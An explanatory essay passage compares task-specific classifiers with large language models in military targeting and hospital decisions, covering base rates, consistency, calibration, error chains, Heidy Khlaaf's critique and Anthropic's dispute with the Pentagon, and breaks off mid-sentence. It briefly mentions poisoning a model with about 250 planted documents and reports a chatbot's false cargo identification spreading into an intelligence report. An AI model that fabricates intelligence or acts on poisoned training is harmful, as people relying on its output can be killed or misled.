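# Large language models and task-specific machine learning in high-stakes decisions: accuracy, determinism and predictability

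## The two kinds of system and what reliability means

People now use both task-specific machine-learning systems and large language models (LLMs) in decisions where an error can kill, such as whether a patient goes to intensive care or whether a vehicle in a satellite image carries missiles. A task-specific system is a model trained on labelled data to do one defined job. Hospitals, armed forces and regulators have relied on such systems for years. An LLM is a general-purpose model that produces text one small piece at a time, and many LLMs now accept images too. LLMs are now sometimes replacing the older systems and sometimes being added on top of them, and critics object that LLMs are less accurate, less deterministic and less predictable than those systems.

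Any one of those complaints can be true of a system when the others are not. How far each could be true depends first on how the two kinds of system turn an input into an output.

### How a classifier produces a label

A classifier is a task-specific system that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, usually with a score. To build one, developers need examples whose correct labels are already known. *Classification on imbalanced data*, a tutorial for Google's machine-learning library TensorFlow, uses 284,807 credit-card transactions, of which 492 were frauds. The developer divides the examples into a training set, a validation set and a test set. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its scores for the training examples agree with the labels as closely as the method allows. The developer uses the validation set to compare versions during development,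 and holds back the test set until the end because a model can do well on examples it has in effect memorised and badly on new ones.

The model outputs a number for each new input, and a person has to decide what to do with it. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a page from the company's machine-learning course, gives the example of a spam filter that scores one email at 0.99 and another at 0.51. With the threshold at 0.5, both go to the spam folder; at 0.95, only the first does. Raising the threshold generally means fewer false alarms and more misses, so whoever sets it is choosing which errors to accept. Google advises against a threshold of 0.5 where one kind of error is worse than the other or where one class is rare. Both are usually true in hospitals and armies.

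A published military case follows the same steps. In *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion*, Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020) started with satellite images of 101 known missile sites in China. For each site they also took four images of the ground five kilometres to its north, south, east and west, which gave them 404 examples of "not a missile site". They added altered copies of the images to both groups, trained a neural network on the result, and ran it over about 90,000 square kilometres of south-east China that contained none of the 101 sites. The software cut the region into about 19.7 million overlapping squares, scored each one, and dropped those that scored below 0.9.

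### How an LLM produces an answer

An LLM starts from a context, which holds the user's prompt and may also hold the developer's instructions, earlier conversation and retrieved documents. Software breaks this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on randomness in AI systems, go through what happens next. The model computes a raw score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A formula called the softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

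$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the raw score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness enters the choice.

Their toy example is a customer-support assistant in a refund dispute, with a vocabulary of only four tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, deny the request. Raw scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 become, at a temperature of 1, probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. A program that always takes the likeliest token will look up the order every time. A program that draws at random in proportion to the probabilities will deny the request about once in fifty runs. At a temperature of 0.5 that denial becomes a one-in-a-thousand event, and at 2 it happens about 8% of the time. Nothing about the customer or the model has changed in between. (At a temperature of zero the formula would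 divide by zero, so software generally treats that setting as an order to take the likeliest token.)

The program appends the chosen token to the context and repeats the whole calculation for the next one, until the model produces an end marker or the answer reaches a length limit. Because each token becomes part of the input for those after it, one early difference can change the rest of the answer. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows up to 50,000<sup>20</sup>, or about 9.5 × 10<sup>93</sup>, continuations of twenty tokens.

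The value 0.637 is the probability of this token as a continuation of this text, but it is easily misread as the chance that looking up the order is the right thing to do. A classifier's score, by contrast, at least refers to the question its developers trained it on.

### What follows from the difference

A yes/no classifier can make two kinds of error, false alarms and missed cases, and testers can count both. It also assigns a label to inputs that fit none of its labels, so a missile detector will give a score to a photograph of a cat. An LLM that describes a satellite image can make any error that text can express. It can name the wrong vehicle, put the right vehicle in the wrong place, add an escort that is not there, or cite a report that does not exist. The last two are fabrications, false content that the model presents as fact, which many people call hallucinations.

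*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) links these errors mathematically to the errors of classifiers. It considers a yes/no classifier that sorts possible responses into valid ones and errors, and shows that the statistical factors that make such a classifier fail also make a language model generate false text, even if the training data contain no errors. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training can be expected to fabricate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The result describes what this training tends to produce, but errors are not logically inevitable, since a model that always outputs "I don't know" never states a falsehood, though it would be useless.

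The other consequence is a difference in scope. Hydari and Iqbal describe the models at the core of these systems as adaptable to many tasks, which is their main attraction. But it also means that a doctor can paste blood results into an LLM and ask for the patient's risk of death, although nobody trained or tested the model for that. A missile-site detector can do little beyond the task its developers tested, while an LLM needs a new test for each new use and runs just as smoothly if the user skips it.

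Developers can instruct an LLM to reply with one of two words, "launcher" or "other". Testers can then score it exactly like a classifier and compare the two directly. This comparison leaves out the errors that the LLM would make in free text.

The two kinds of system are also often combined, with an LLM reading the output of classifiers. The LLM can call a classifier as a tool, and the result, such as a detector's list of alarms or a patient's risk score, enters its context like any other text. The LLM's summary then includes any false alarms from the classifier, and it can also misreport the correct ones.

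### Why one accuracy figure says little

Suppose a detector examines 1,000 vehicles, of which 50 are missile launchers. It raises an alarm on 90% of the launchers and clears 90% of the other vehicles.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launchers | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Other vehicles | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all outputs that are correct, here 900 of 1,000 (45 + 855), or 90%. Recall is the share of true cases that the system finds, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, here only 45 of 140, or 32%. An officer who acts on an alarm from this detector will therefore be wrong about two times in three, even though its accuracy is 90%.

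A system that never raises an alarm would be right about all 950 ordinary vehicles and wrong about all 50 launchers. Its accuracy would be 95%, higher than the detector's, but its recall would be zero. Google's course includes a similar example, in which a class appears 1% of the time and a model that always predicts "negative" is 99% accurate "despite being useless". On TensorFlow's credit-card data, a system that lets every transaction through would be more than 99.8% accurate.

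The cause is the base rate, the share of true cases among all cases. If $r$ is recall, $f$ the share of negatives that set off an alarm and $b$ the base rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

A detector with $r = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$ has a precision of 90% at a base rate of one half. The same detector's precision is 32% at a base rate of 5%, the case in the table, and about 4% at 0.5%, or 50 launchers among 10,000 vehicles.

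Cannaday and colleagues' missile-site detector shows this happening in practice. They tested it by cross-validation, a method in which each example takes a turn as test data. It found 99.0% of the sites and cleared 99.8% of the other images, for an average accuracy of 99.4%. It missed about one site in 101 and raised a false alarm on about one in 404 of the other images. In the real search, only 2,079 of 19.7 million squares scored above the threshold, roughly one in 9,500 and far fewer than the test figures would suggest. After the software merged neighbouring detections, 354 candidate sites remained. These included all 16 known missile sites, so recall was 100%, but the other 338 were false alarms, so precision was 4.5%. The researchers had expected this kind of problem. They estimated that a detector with 99% accuracy on small image squares would make 88,000 errors over 10,000 square kilometres.

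They reduced false alarms by running further detectors for smaller objects, such as launch pads and missile transporters, at each candidate site and combining the results. One version cut false alarms from 338 to 39 and still found all 16 sites. Another cut them to 11 but missed one site. Which version is better depends on how serious a missed missile site is compared with an analyst's wasted time, and neither accuracy nor any other single measure can determine that.

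AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a popular measure that doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a system scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. According to Google's *Classification*, coin flips would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1.0. AUROC is useful for checking whether a model can tell the classes apart at all. But it doesn't account for how rare the positives are, because it always compares one positive with one negative, and Google recommends it for comparing models where the classes are roughly balanced. The missile-site detector, whose alarms were wrong more than nineteen times in twenty, had an AUROC of 0.99995 in cross-validation.

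A score also depends on the cases used to measure it. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases on which developers trained or tested a system and those it handles in use, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or an enemy covers its launchers with different netting. A change in the base rate is one form of distribution shift. The missile-site detector's test data had four images of ground near a missile site for every image of a site, while the search region was a whole stretch of the Chinese coast with 16 sites. A claim of "95% accuracy" therefore means little unless the reader also knows the task, how common the target is, and which cases the developers used to measure accuracy.

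### Repeatable, calibrated and still wrong

A system is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output. A deterministic system can still give the same wrong answer every time. A classifier with fixed weights and a fixed threshold is nearly deterministic in ordinary use. An LLM that samples its tokens at random is not, and even at a temperature of zero, identical prompts can give different answers, mostly because of how servers process requests. Hydari and Iqbal also caution against treating zero as the safe setting, because always choosing the most likely token can make text repetitive.

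Strict determinism is a harsh test for text, because two answers can differ in wording but agree in substance. Consistency is a more forgiving measure of how far repeated runs of the same task agree in result. In the Princeton University paper *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give the example of an airline's assistant that approves the same refund request three times out of five. They score consistency by running each task repeatedly, taking the share of successes $p$, and computing $(2p-1)^2$. The score is 1 if the task always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

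Two systems with 60% accuracy can differ greatly in how predictable their failures are. One succeeds every time on the same 60 tasks out of 100 and fails every time on the other 40, so its consistency is 1. The other has a 60% chance of succeeding on each task, so its consistency is 0.04. People can learn which tasks the first system fails and stop giving it those tasks. They can't do this with the second system because it is equally likely to fail on every task.

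Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated system claims 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a software team that lets a program block code changes whenever it is at least 85% confident of a bug, then finds that the program's 90% claims are right only 55% of the time. Good calibration would prevent that mismatch, but it would not tell the team which warnings to believe. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

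That forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to the cases that turn out right than to the ones that turn out wrong. Researchers can measure it with AUROC, applied this time to the system's confidence in its own answers. Discrimination is useful even without calibration, because if the ranking is sound, a hospital can accept the most confident half of the outputs and send the rest to a doctor, even when the stated percentages are inaccurate. The Brier score measures calibration and discrimination together. It squares the gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and averages the result over all cases, so lower is better. A system that is right 70% of the time and always claims 70% scores 0.21. One that is right equally often but claims 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong scores about 0.03.

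Calibration and discrimination both contribute to predictability, which is how well a user, or the system itself, can predict which cases the system will get wrong. Predictability and determinism are separate properties, though people sometimes use the words as synonyms. A deterministic classifier can mislabel one X-ray in a hundred with no sign of which one, and running it again will only reproduce the error.

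### Four dimensions of reliability

Engineers who build aircraft, reactors and cars dealt with these overlapping measures of reliability long before LLMs existed. Rabanser and colleagues surveyed those industries' standards and found four concerns that recur under different names: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They study AI agents, meaning LLMs that act through tools, but the same concerns apply equally to classifiers.

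Consistency means that a system behaves the same way each time under the same conditions. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires flight-critical software to execute deterministically, and rail standards require predictable interlocking so that signals never send two trains into conflict. Robustness is how well a system copes when conditions are not normal. Aviation sensors must pass tests at extreme temperatures and under vibration, with the aim that performance declines gradually rather than collapsing. For an LLM, the change in conditions may be as small as a reworded prompt or a date in a different format.

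In this scheme, predictability covers whether a system can detect that it is likely to fail and hand over or stop. Nuclear regulators model thousands of possible failures in advance, and many safety systems switch to a reduced mode when uncertainty grows too large. Safety here means only how severe the consequences are when the system fails. US aviation rules set a target of no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours but allow minor faults far more often. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the danger of a system that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%.

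Rabanser and colleagues accept that reliability needs no separate assessment in a system that is never wrong, because such a system is trivially consistent and can safely claim total confidence. Two systems that make errors can have equal accuracy and still differ in every other respect. The researchers also accept that more is not always better on each dimension of reliability. A brainstorming program that produced the same ideas every time would be highly consistent but not very useful, though variety is harder to justify in a triage score.

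Rabanser and colleagues note that classical engineering defines reliability more strictly, as the probability that a system will do its job without failing for a stated time under stated conditions. Applying this definition requires knowing what counts as a failure, what demands the system will meet and where its operating limits lie. Engineers can at least specify these for a missile-site detector: a failure is a wrong label, the input is satellite imagery at a known resolution, and the search area has borders. Rabanser and colleagues argue that none of the three is yet well defined for LLM agents. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, it may encounter web pages and instructions that nobody listed in advance, and the data and software around it keep changing. Rabanser and colleagues offer their four dimensions as something researchers can measure in the meantime, and do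 not claim to replace the older definition.

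## The case for keeping to task-specific systems

Heidy Khlaaf is a safety engineer and the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation. In a March 2026 PBS interview, *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Modern Warfare*, she said that armed forces have used AI since the 1960s, and that until a few years ago they relied on models trained on specific data for a specific mission. She said they are now moving to something "much less deterministic, much less predictable" that is also neither accurate nor reliable. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), the US military's targeting platform, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals, and already uses an LLM, Anthropic's Claude, to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes.

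Khlaaf has made her case in interviews, a written statement and a paper. Put together, its premises are these:

1. Fields in which failures kill people demand a defined task, a defined range of operating conditions and measured failure rates.
2. Engineers can specify and test a purpose-built model in that way, and cannot do so with a general one.
3. General commercial models are less accurate than purpose-built models on military tasks.
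4. LLMs fabricate because of the way they generate text, so the problem will persist.
5. Human review does not rescue an unreliable system, so a model that is unfit for autonomous weapons, which attack without a person's approval, is also unfit for decision support, in which software recommends and a person decides.
6. Commercial models learn from public data that an adversary can tamper with, and Khlaaf, citing Anthropic, says that about 250 planted documents are enough to change a model's behaviour.

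These fields have adopted the rule that tasks must be defined and failure rates measured, and no experiment could refute it. Most of the other premises are empirical. Researchers can measure which models are more accurate on military tasks, how often LLMs fabricate, how many errors reviewers catch and how easily outsiders can corrupt training data. The premise about specification and testing is partly a matter of definition, since a model for any task has no single task to specify. It also depends partly on what testers can manage in practice.

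### A claim that a test can refute

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) explains that safety engineers judge a system against a narrow claim that a test could prove false. For example, the claim might be that a detector finds at least 95% of launchers in cloudless daylight images at half-metre resolution and raises no more than one false alarm per 100 square kilometres. A tester can collect such images and count the launchers found and the false alarms. The claim that an assistant "helps analysts understand the battlefield" can't be tested this way because it doesn't specify anything to count.

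A classifier learns its task from labelled examples, so Khlaaf and colleagues treat the training data as the model's specification. Anyone who wants to know what Cannaday and colleagues' missile-site detector is for can inspect the images used to train it. A buyer of a commercial LLM can't do the same, because the model was trained on web-scale text and human workers' ratings, and outsiders can't fully trace either. Military and safety-critical systems normally require traceability, which means documenting everything that goes into them during development and manufacture.

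The paper is mainly about personal data. It argues that a debate about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons has distracted governments from the use of commercial models for surveillance and targeting, and concludes that armed forces may have to keep such models away from military systems altogether. A military could instead train a general model entirely on its own data. The paper accepts that this would help with traceability, but argues that the model would still be inaccurate and that adversaries could still extract its data by observing its outputs.

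Testers can properly evaluate an LLM if they restrict it to a classifier's labels, though the result applies only to that version, with that prompt, on that kind of image. Khlaaf's objection that nobody can test a general model has more force against the decision-support systems she described to PBS, in which a model takes in satellite images, social media and intercepted messages and recommends what to do. Nobody can list the inputs and questions such a system will receive, so testers can't draw a representative sample of them. She added that the companies selling these systems often do the evaluations themselves, whereas defence procurement used to require independent verification.

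Khlaaf and colleagues also state that deep neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data, and war is full of situations that nobody trained for. If the claim is right, it counts against task-specific image classifiers as well as large language models, because a modern image classifier is usually a deep neural network too. The classifier's only advantage in this respect would be that its developers can more easily say where its limits are.

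### The missing comparison

The premise that general models are less accurate on military tasks matters most to an officer choosing between two systems, and it has the least public evidence behind it. Khlaaf told PBS that a lot of research has shown it, but she named no study. *Mind the Gap* has one sentence on the point, stating that narrow models built for specific military purposes are more effective at a given task. It cites Agarwal's *Small Language Models*, a 2023 magazine article about alternatives to LLMs from Apple and Microsoft, and Zhou and colleagues' *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, published in *Nature* in 2024. Both are about language models, and neither title mentions a military task or a comparison with a military classifier. Khlaaf therefore cites no public head-to-head test. Armed forces may have run some in secret, and the premise may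 well be true, but a reader can't check it from her sources.

Khlaaf's accuracy figures don't supply the missing evidence. In a statement on the AI Now website, she put generative AI's accuracy at "often" 50%, and in an August 2026 interview, Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, she put the baseline accuracy of AI in warfare at 30 to 60%. She gave no source for either figure. Both are similar to the published figures for Maven, which Military Times reported as roughly 60% for identifying objects. That task is done by a vision model, so a poor result is evidence about the older technology.

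Khlaaf accepts this, but argues that LLMs are worse. She told PBS that models trained to detect tanks already had accuracy problems before LLMs arrived, and mentioned an Air Force targeting model that was 25% accurate in practice when its users had believed it was 90% accurate. She thinks armed forces should have improved those models instead of adopting LLMs. The paper's main examples of lethal error come from Israel's Lavender and Gospel, which helped to select targets in Gaza and are not foundation models, the general-purpose class that includes LLMs. (Defense One's *Researchers sound alarm on dual-use AI for defense*, a news report on the paper, described Lavender as a foundation model, but the paper explicitly says it is not.) Khlaaf's argument about targeting therefore gives no reason to trust task-specific systems either, since they could be better than LLMs and still fall below the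 standard she wants.

Fine-tuning makes the ranking harder to test. Khlaaf and colleagues describe how AI companies and armed forces are training commercial models further on military data to adapt them to the battlefield. A fair comparison would have to include these adapted models, because a result for an off-the-shelf chatbot would be weak evidence of how they perform.

### Fabrication as a built-in fault

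Khlaaf writes in her statement that fabrication is "an inherent property" of LLMs because they are probabilistic, and that the companies that make them expect it to continue. Her conclusion is reasonable, but "probabilistic" can mislead, because an LLM that always picks the most likely token can still state falsehoods. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a better, statistical explanation, in which fabrication is a strong tendency but not inevitable. Testers have to measure how often it happens in a given use.

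Other errors in text can be just as dangerous. Khlaaf told Democracy Now! about an Associated Press investigation into Israel's use of LLMs to translate intercepted Arabic. In one case the software confused "payment" with "payload", and people ended up on a target list before someone caught the mistake. A tank detector avoids this kind of error only because it can't translate Arabic at all.

The most serious known case came during the war with Iran in the spring of 2026. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report that circulated in the US military, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* (The Indian Express), an analyst had given a chatbot classified signals intelligence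 and open-source information, including details of the ship's manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write the report. Aircraft were in the air and troops were preparing to board when officials looked at the intelligence more closely and found the error.

The story comes from anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. It is unclear whether the chatbot invented the nuclear components or misread an ambiguous entry in the manifest. If the account is accurate, it shows that an LLM's error can spread far through a military organisation. It doesn't show that a task-specific system would have done better, because the job was to read and explain mixed documents. The realistic alternative was an analyst working without AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford,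 told Keating (*Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, 2026) that there were always bad intelligence officers who didn't question their data. She thinks AI makes it much easier for them to be confident and much harder to see where the data came from.

### From autonomous weapons to decision support

Anthropic has said that its models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Khlaaf argues that they must also be too unreliable for decision support, because decision support differs only in that a person approves the recommendation, and people tend to accept a machine's recommendations without checking them (automation bias). Human Rights Watch warns in *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) that decision support can also degrade the human judgment that compliance with the laws of war depends on.

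Whether the inference holds depends on how many errors reviewers catch. If a system is wrong in a share $e$ of cases and reviewers catch a share $c$ of its errors, then the share of cases in which an error gets through is

$$e\,(1-c)$$

Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of its targets and a commander will tolerate 1%. Reviewers must then catch nine errors out of ten. If they catch almost none, Khlaaf is right that decision support and autonomy amount to the same thing. If they catch 95%, the same model is unfit for autonomous use and acceptable for decision support. (This ignores the correct recommendations that reviewers wrongly reject.)

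Khlaaf expects a low catch rate because of the speed at which targets are selected. She told PBS that the US military hopes to use Maven to select a thousand targets in an hour, and that it claims a cell of 20 people can do work that once took 2,000. If those 20 people reviewed the thousand targets, with one reviewer per target, each would have 72 seconds per target. The case of the Chinese ship is mixed evidence. Keating calls it an apparent textbook example of automation bias, and the analyst did pass on a false answer. But other people stopped the operation, and they had time to check because boarding a ship takes longer than approving a target on a screen.

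### Errors in a chain

A targeting decision usually depends on several systems, each using the output of others. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, which the conflict-monitoring group Airwars made with the AI Now Institute and released in July 2026, follows a fictional strike through such a chain, from the first sensor data to the damage assessment.

An army is watching a disused community centre that an anomaly detector has flagged in satellite images. Someone's phone enters the area and sends a text message. An LLM translates the message, and the words "launching soon" in the translation trigger an emergency protocol. Software matches the phone to a 30-year-old man. A decision-tree model, which sorts people by a series of questions, rates his likelihood of belonging to the enemy force at seven out of ten, just enough to classify him as a member. Because the threat now seems imminent, an analyst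 has three minutes to review the evidence, which includes machine-translated social media posts, an analysis of his contacts and camera sightings near an enemy base. The analyst skips some of it and confirms the rating. A drone's vision software then reports men loading crates onto trucks, and the analyst recommends a strike.

In this story, LLMs only translate and help read social media. Task-specific models do most of the rest, and Airwars lists faults in those too: they mistake ordinary changes for threats, classify civilians as combatants and misidentify people by their movements. The story is an illustration and gives no error rates. Commenting on the story, Khlaaf told Democracy Now! that the algorithms are "chained together" and build on one another's flaws. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, similarly warns that a partly hallucinated intelligence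 assessment could feed into a targeting recommendation that someone approves in seconds.

A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a correct result needs four steps, that each step is right 90% of the time, and that errors at one step are independent of errors at the others. The chance that all four are right is

$$0.9^4 = 0.6561$$

or about 66%. A chain of steps that each look respectable is wrong somewhere in one case out of three.

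Real steps are rarely independent. Suppose each of four steps is right in 90% of cases in actual use. If their errors never overlap, as when one step fails only at night and another only by day, 60% of cases will be entirely right. If all four steps fail on the same cases, for example whenever smoke covers the area, 90% will be. The true figure can be anywhere between the two. However, developers may have measured each step's 90% accuracy only on cases where every earlier step was right. In that case, 66% of cases will be entirely right, whether or not the steps are independent.

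Overlapping errors make the chain right more often, but they also make its failures harder to notice. In the fictional strike, a wrong translation would add false evidence and cut the analyst's time to three minutes. The same kind of LLM also translates the social media posts that the analyst uses to check the man's rating. If four systems that are each wrong one time in ten check the same fact, all four will be wrong once in 10,000 cases when their errors are independent, but once in ten when their errors share a cause, and their agreement will then look like confirmation.

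Something like this happened on 28 February 2026, when a US missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, drawing on Bloomberg's account of an unpublished Pentagon investigation, reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed a military facility, and later steps repeated the mistake. The strike is poor evidence against LLMs, however, because the reporting doesn't establish that AI chose the school, and the former officials who spoke to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, blamed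 the people who maintained the target list.

Multiplying the accuracies of the steps in a chain also doesn't favor either kind of system. Replacing one of the four 90% steps with an LLM that is right 70% of the time lowers the chain's accuracy from 66% to 51%. But an LLM that replaced two steps and was right 85% of the time would raise it from 66% to 69%, because the chain would be shorter. Judging which case is more realistic requires an accuracy comparison that is missing from Khlaaf's sources.

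## The case for general-purpose models, with or without limits on their role

Khlaaf compares an LLM with a model built and tested for the same job. Advocates of wide LLM adoption in armed forces and hospitals usually begin their case with work that no other software does and staff have no time for. Anthropic and some researchers accept much of that argument but want an LLM's role to depend on how reliable it has proved.

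The US government is the most powerful advocate of wide adoption. In January 2026 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, sent its commanders an AI strategy signed by its secretary, Pete Hegseth (Department of War, 2026). The strategy describes adoption as "a race" driven by the pace of commercial innovation (GovCIO Media & Research, *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*). Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, report that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, thinks the department has used too little AI and must now integrate it quickly across its workforce.

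### Work that no classifier does

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a conference in March 2026 that commanders used to consult eight or nine systems, which the Maven targeting platform now combines in one. Stanley is hardly neutral, since he runs the Pentagon's adoption of AI and was speaking at an event held by Palantir, which makes Maven. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), Project Maven began in 2017 with computer vision that searched drone footage for militants' hideouts, and Claude became part of it in late 2024. A commander can now ask the software for a list of radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by strategic importance, and get a new list after it has processed the damage reports.

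His example still shows a limit of task-specific systems. A developer has to choose a classifier's labels and collect examples before training starts. An officer may want to know which of forty damaged sites have received fuel deliveries since the last strike, according to any report in any language. Nobody has a training set for that question, and the answer would be out of date by the time someone made one.

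Hospitals also face more kinds of questions than they could build separate classifiers for. A task-specific model can estimate a patient's risk of sepsis from pulse, temperature and blood results. But a doctor taking over that patient's care may also want to know why a colleague stopped a drug three weeks ago, and the reason may be in one sentence of a scanned letter. For rare diseases, a hospital would struggle to find enough labelled cases to train even one classifier.

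This is a good argument for using LLMs to read documents and combine sources, but not for using them to detect vehicles or score the risk of sepsis, because task-specific systems for those jobs already exist. It also doesn't show that LLMs read documents well, only that they should be compared with a person reading the same documents rather than with a task-specific system.

### Unfamiliar cases

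Another argument for general models is that task-specific ones fail on inputs unlike their training data. A vehicle classifier must assign one of its labels even to a launcher under a new kind of netting. An LLM that accepts images can describe the launcher as an unidentified long vehicle under a cover. Its broader training data may also include something similar, such as a news photograph of the netting.

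The ability to express doubt helps only if the model uses it in the right cases, and broad training doesn't make a model robust to every change. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 LLMs as agents by making the agents' tools fail at random, changing data formats and rewording the instructions. Most models still performed well with the tool failures and new formats, but several did noticeably worse when the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning. The tests covered customer service and general office-style tasks, so they provide little evidence about camouflage, but they suggest that general models have their own weaknesses in places where a user wouldn't think to look.

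### The human process as the baseline

Retired General Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose (2026) that his forces often left a lot of information "on the floor" because they had too few analysts. He favours using AI in target selection because it can go through data much faster than people can. During the war with Iran, the current commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said in a video reported by DefenseScoop (2026) that AI tools sift vast amounts of data in seconds, so that leaders can "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

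If the real alternative is that nobody reads most of the material, even a mediocre model can be a large improvement. Suppose an army intercepts 10,000 messages in a day, of which 100 matter, and its analysts have time to read 1,000. If they pick messages at random and recognise 90% of the important ones they read, they will find nine. Now suppose an LLM goes through all 10,000 first. It flags only 60 of the 100 important messages, along with 5% of the rest, which makes 555 flagged messages in total. The analysts can read all of those, and they will find 54 important ones, six times as many as before. (Real analysts don't pick at random, so the gain would be smaller.)

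This works because the LLM only decides what people read first. When it misses a message, the army is usually no worse off than when the message lay unread. But if the model outputs targets, a false one can kill people whom an overloaded staff would never have considered, so any comparison with the current process has to count wrong strikes as well as missed opportunities. A text classifier could also do the triage in place of an LLM if the army knew in advance what an important message looked like and had labelled examples.

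The Pentagon's public evidence for its position is mostly about speed. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) traces the claim that 20 people with Maven can do the work of 2,000 to a demonstration by the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which used 2003 staffing as its baseline. That figure measures labour saved and doesn't show whether the smaller team chose better targets. The Pentagon has also told Congress that an AI assistant cut the time to validate information about civilians by 97% in an Army exercise. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) points out that nobody has independently verified this figure and that faster validation isn't necessarily more accurate.

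### Improvement with every release

Advocates of wide adoption can also reply that criticism of LLMs goes out of date. A classifier doesn't improve unless someone pays to retrain it, whereas companies release better general models every few months, and each release improves many uses at once. On this view, a military that waits for proof will always be testing an older model than the one its enemies are using. The January strategy reflects this thinking by requiring the Pentagon to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release.

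Capabilities have improved, but reliability improved less in Rabanser and colleagues' tests of 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, while overall reliability rose moderately on a set of customer-service tasks and hardly at all on a set of more open-ended ones. Calibration and compliance with rules improved, but consistency stayed low. Two benchmarks are a narrow basis for a general rule, and the results don't establish how later models behave. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a more accurate release is also more reliable in other respects.

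Frequent releases also make testing harder. A War on the Rocks article (2026) that favours broad adoption notes that the Pentagon's older systems do one task and stay fixed, so testers could examine them once. General models do many tasks and keep changing, so old test results are a poor guide to the current version.

### Limits that depend on reliability

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, sets out the position of Anthropic, the company he runs. He supports the military's use of Claude for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. He also supports partly autonomous weapons, and thinks that fully autonomous ones may one day prove critical to national defence. His objection to them is that today's frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough", and that the necessary guardrails don't exist.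 He says that Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability, and that the Pentagon didn't accept. (He objects to mass surveillance of Americans for a different reason, that it is incompatible with democratic values.)

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026) quotes a Pentagon spokesman who said the military wanted to do neither. Hegseth still insisted on the change, telling Anthropic that other suppliers would never hold a veto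 over his department. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and within days Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two different laws. The California court ruled on 27 August that one designation was illegal and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, holding that the second law doesn't require malicious intent (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the designation stands in the meantime. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted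 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case 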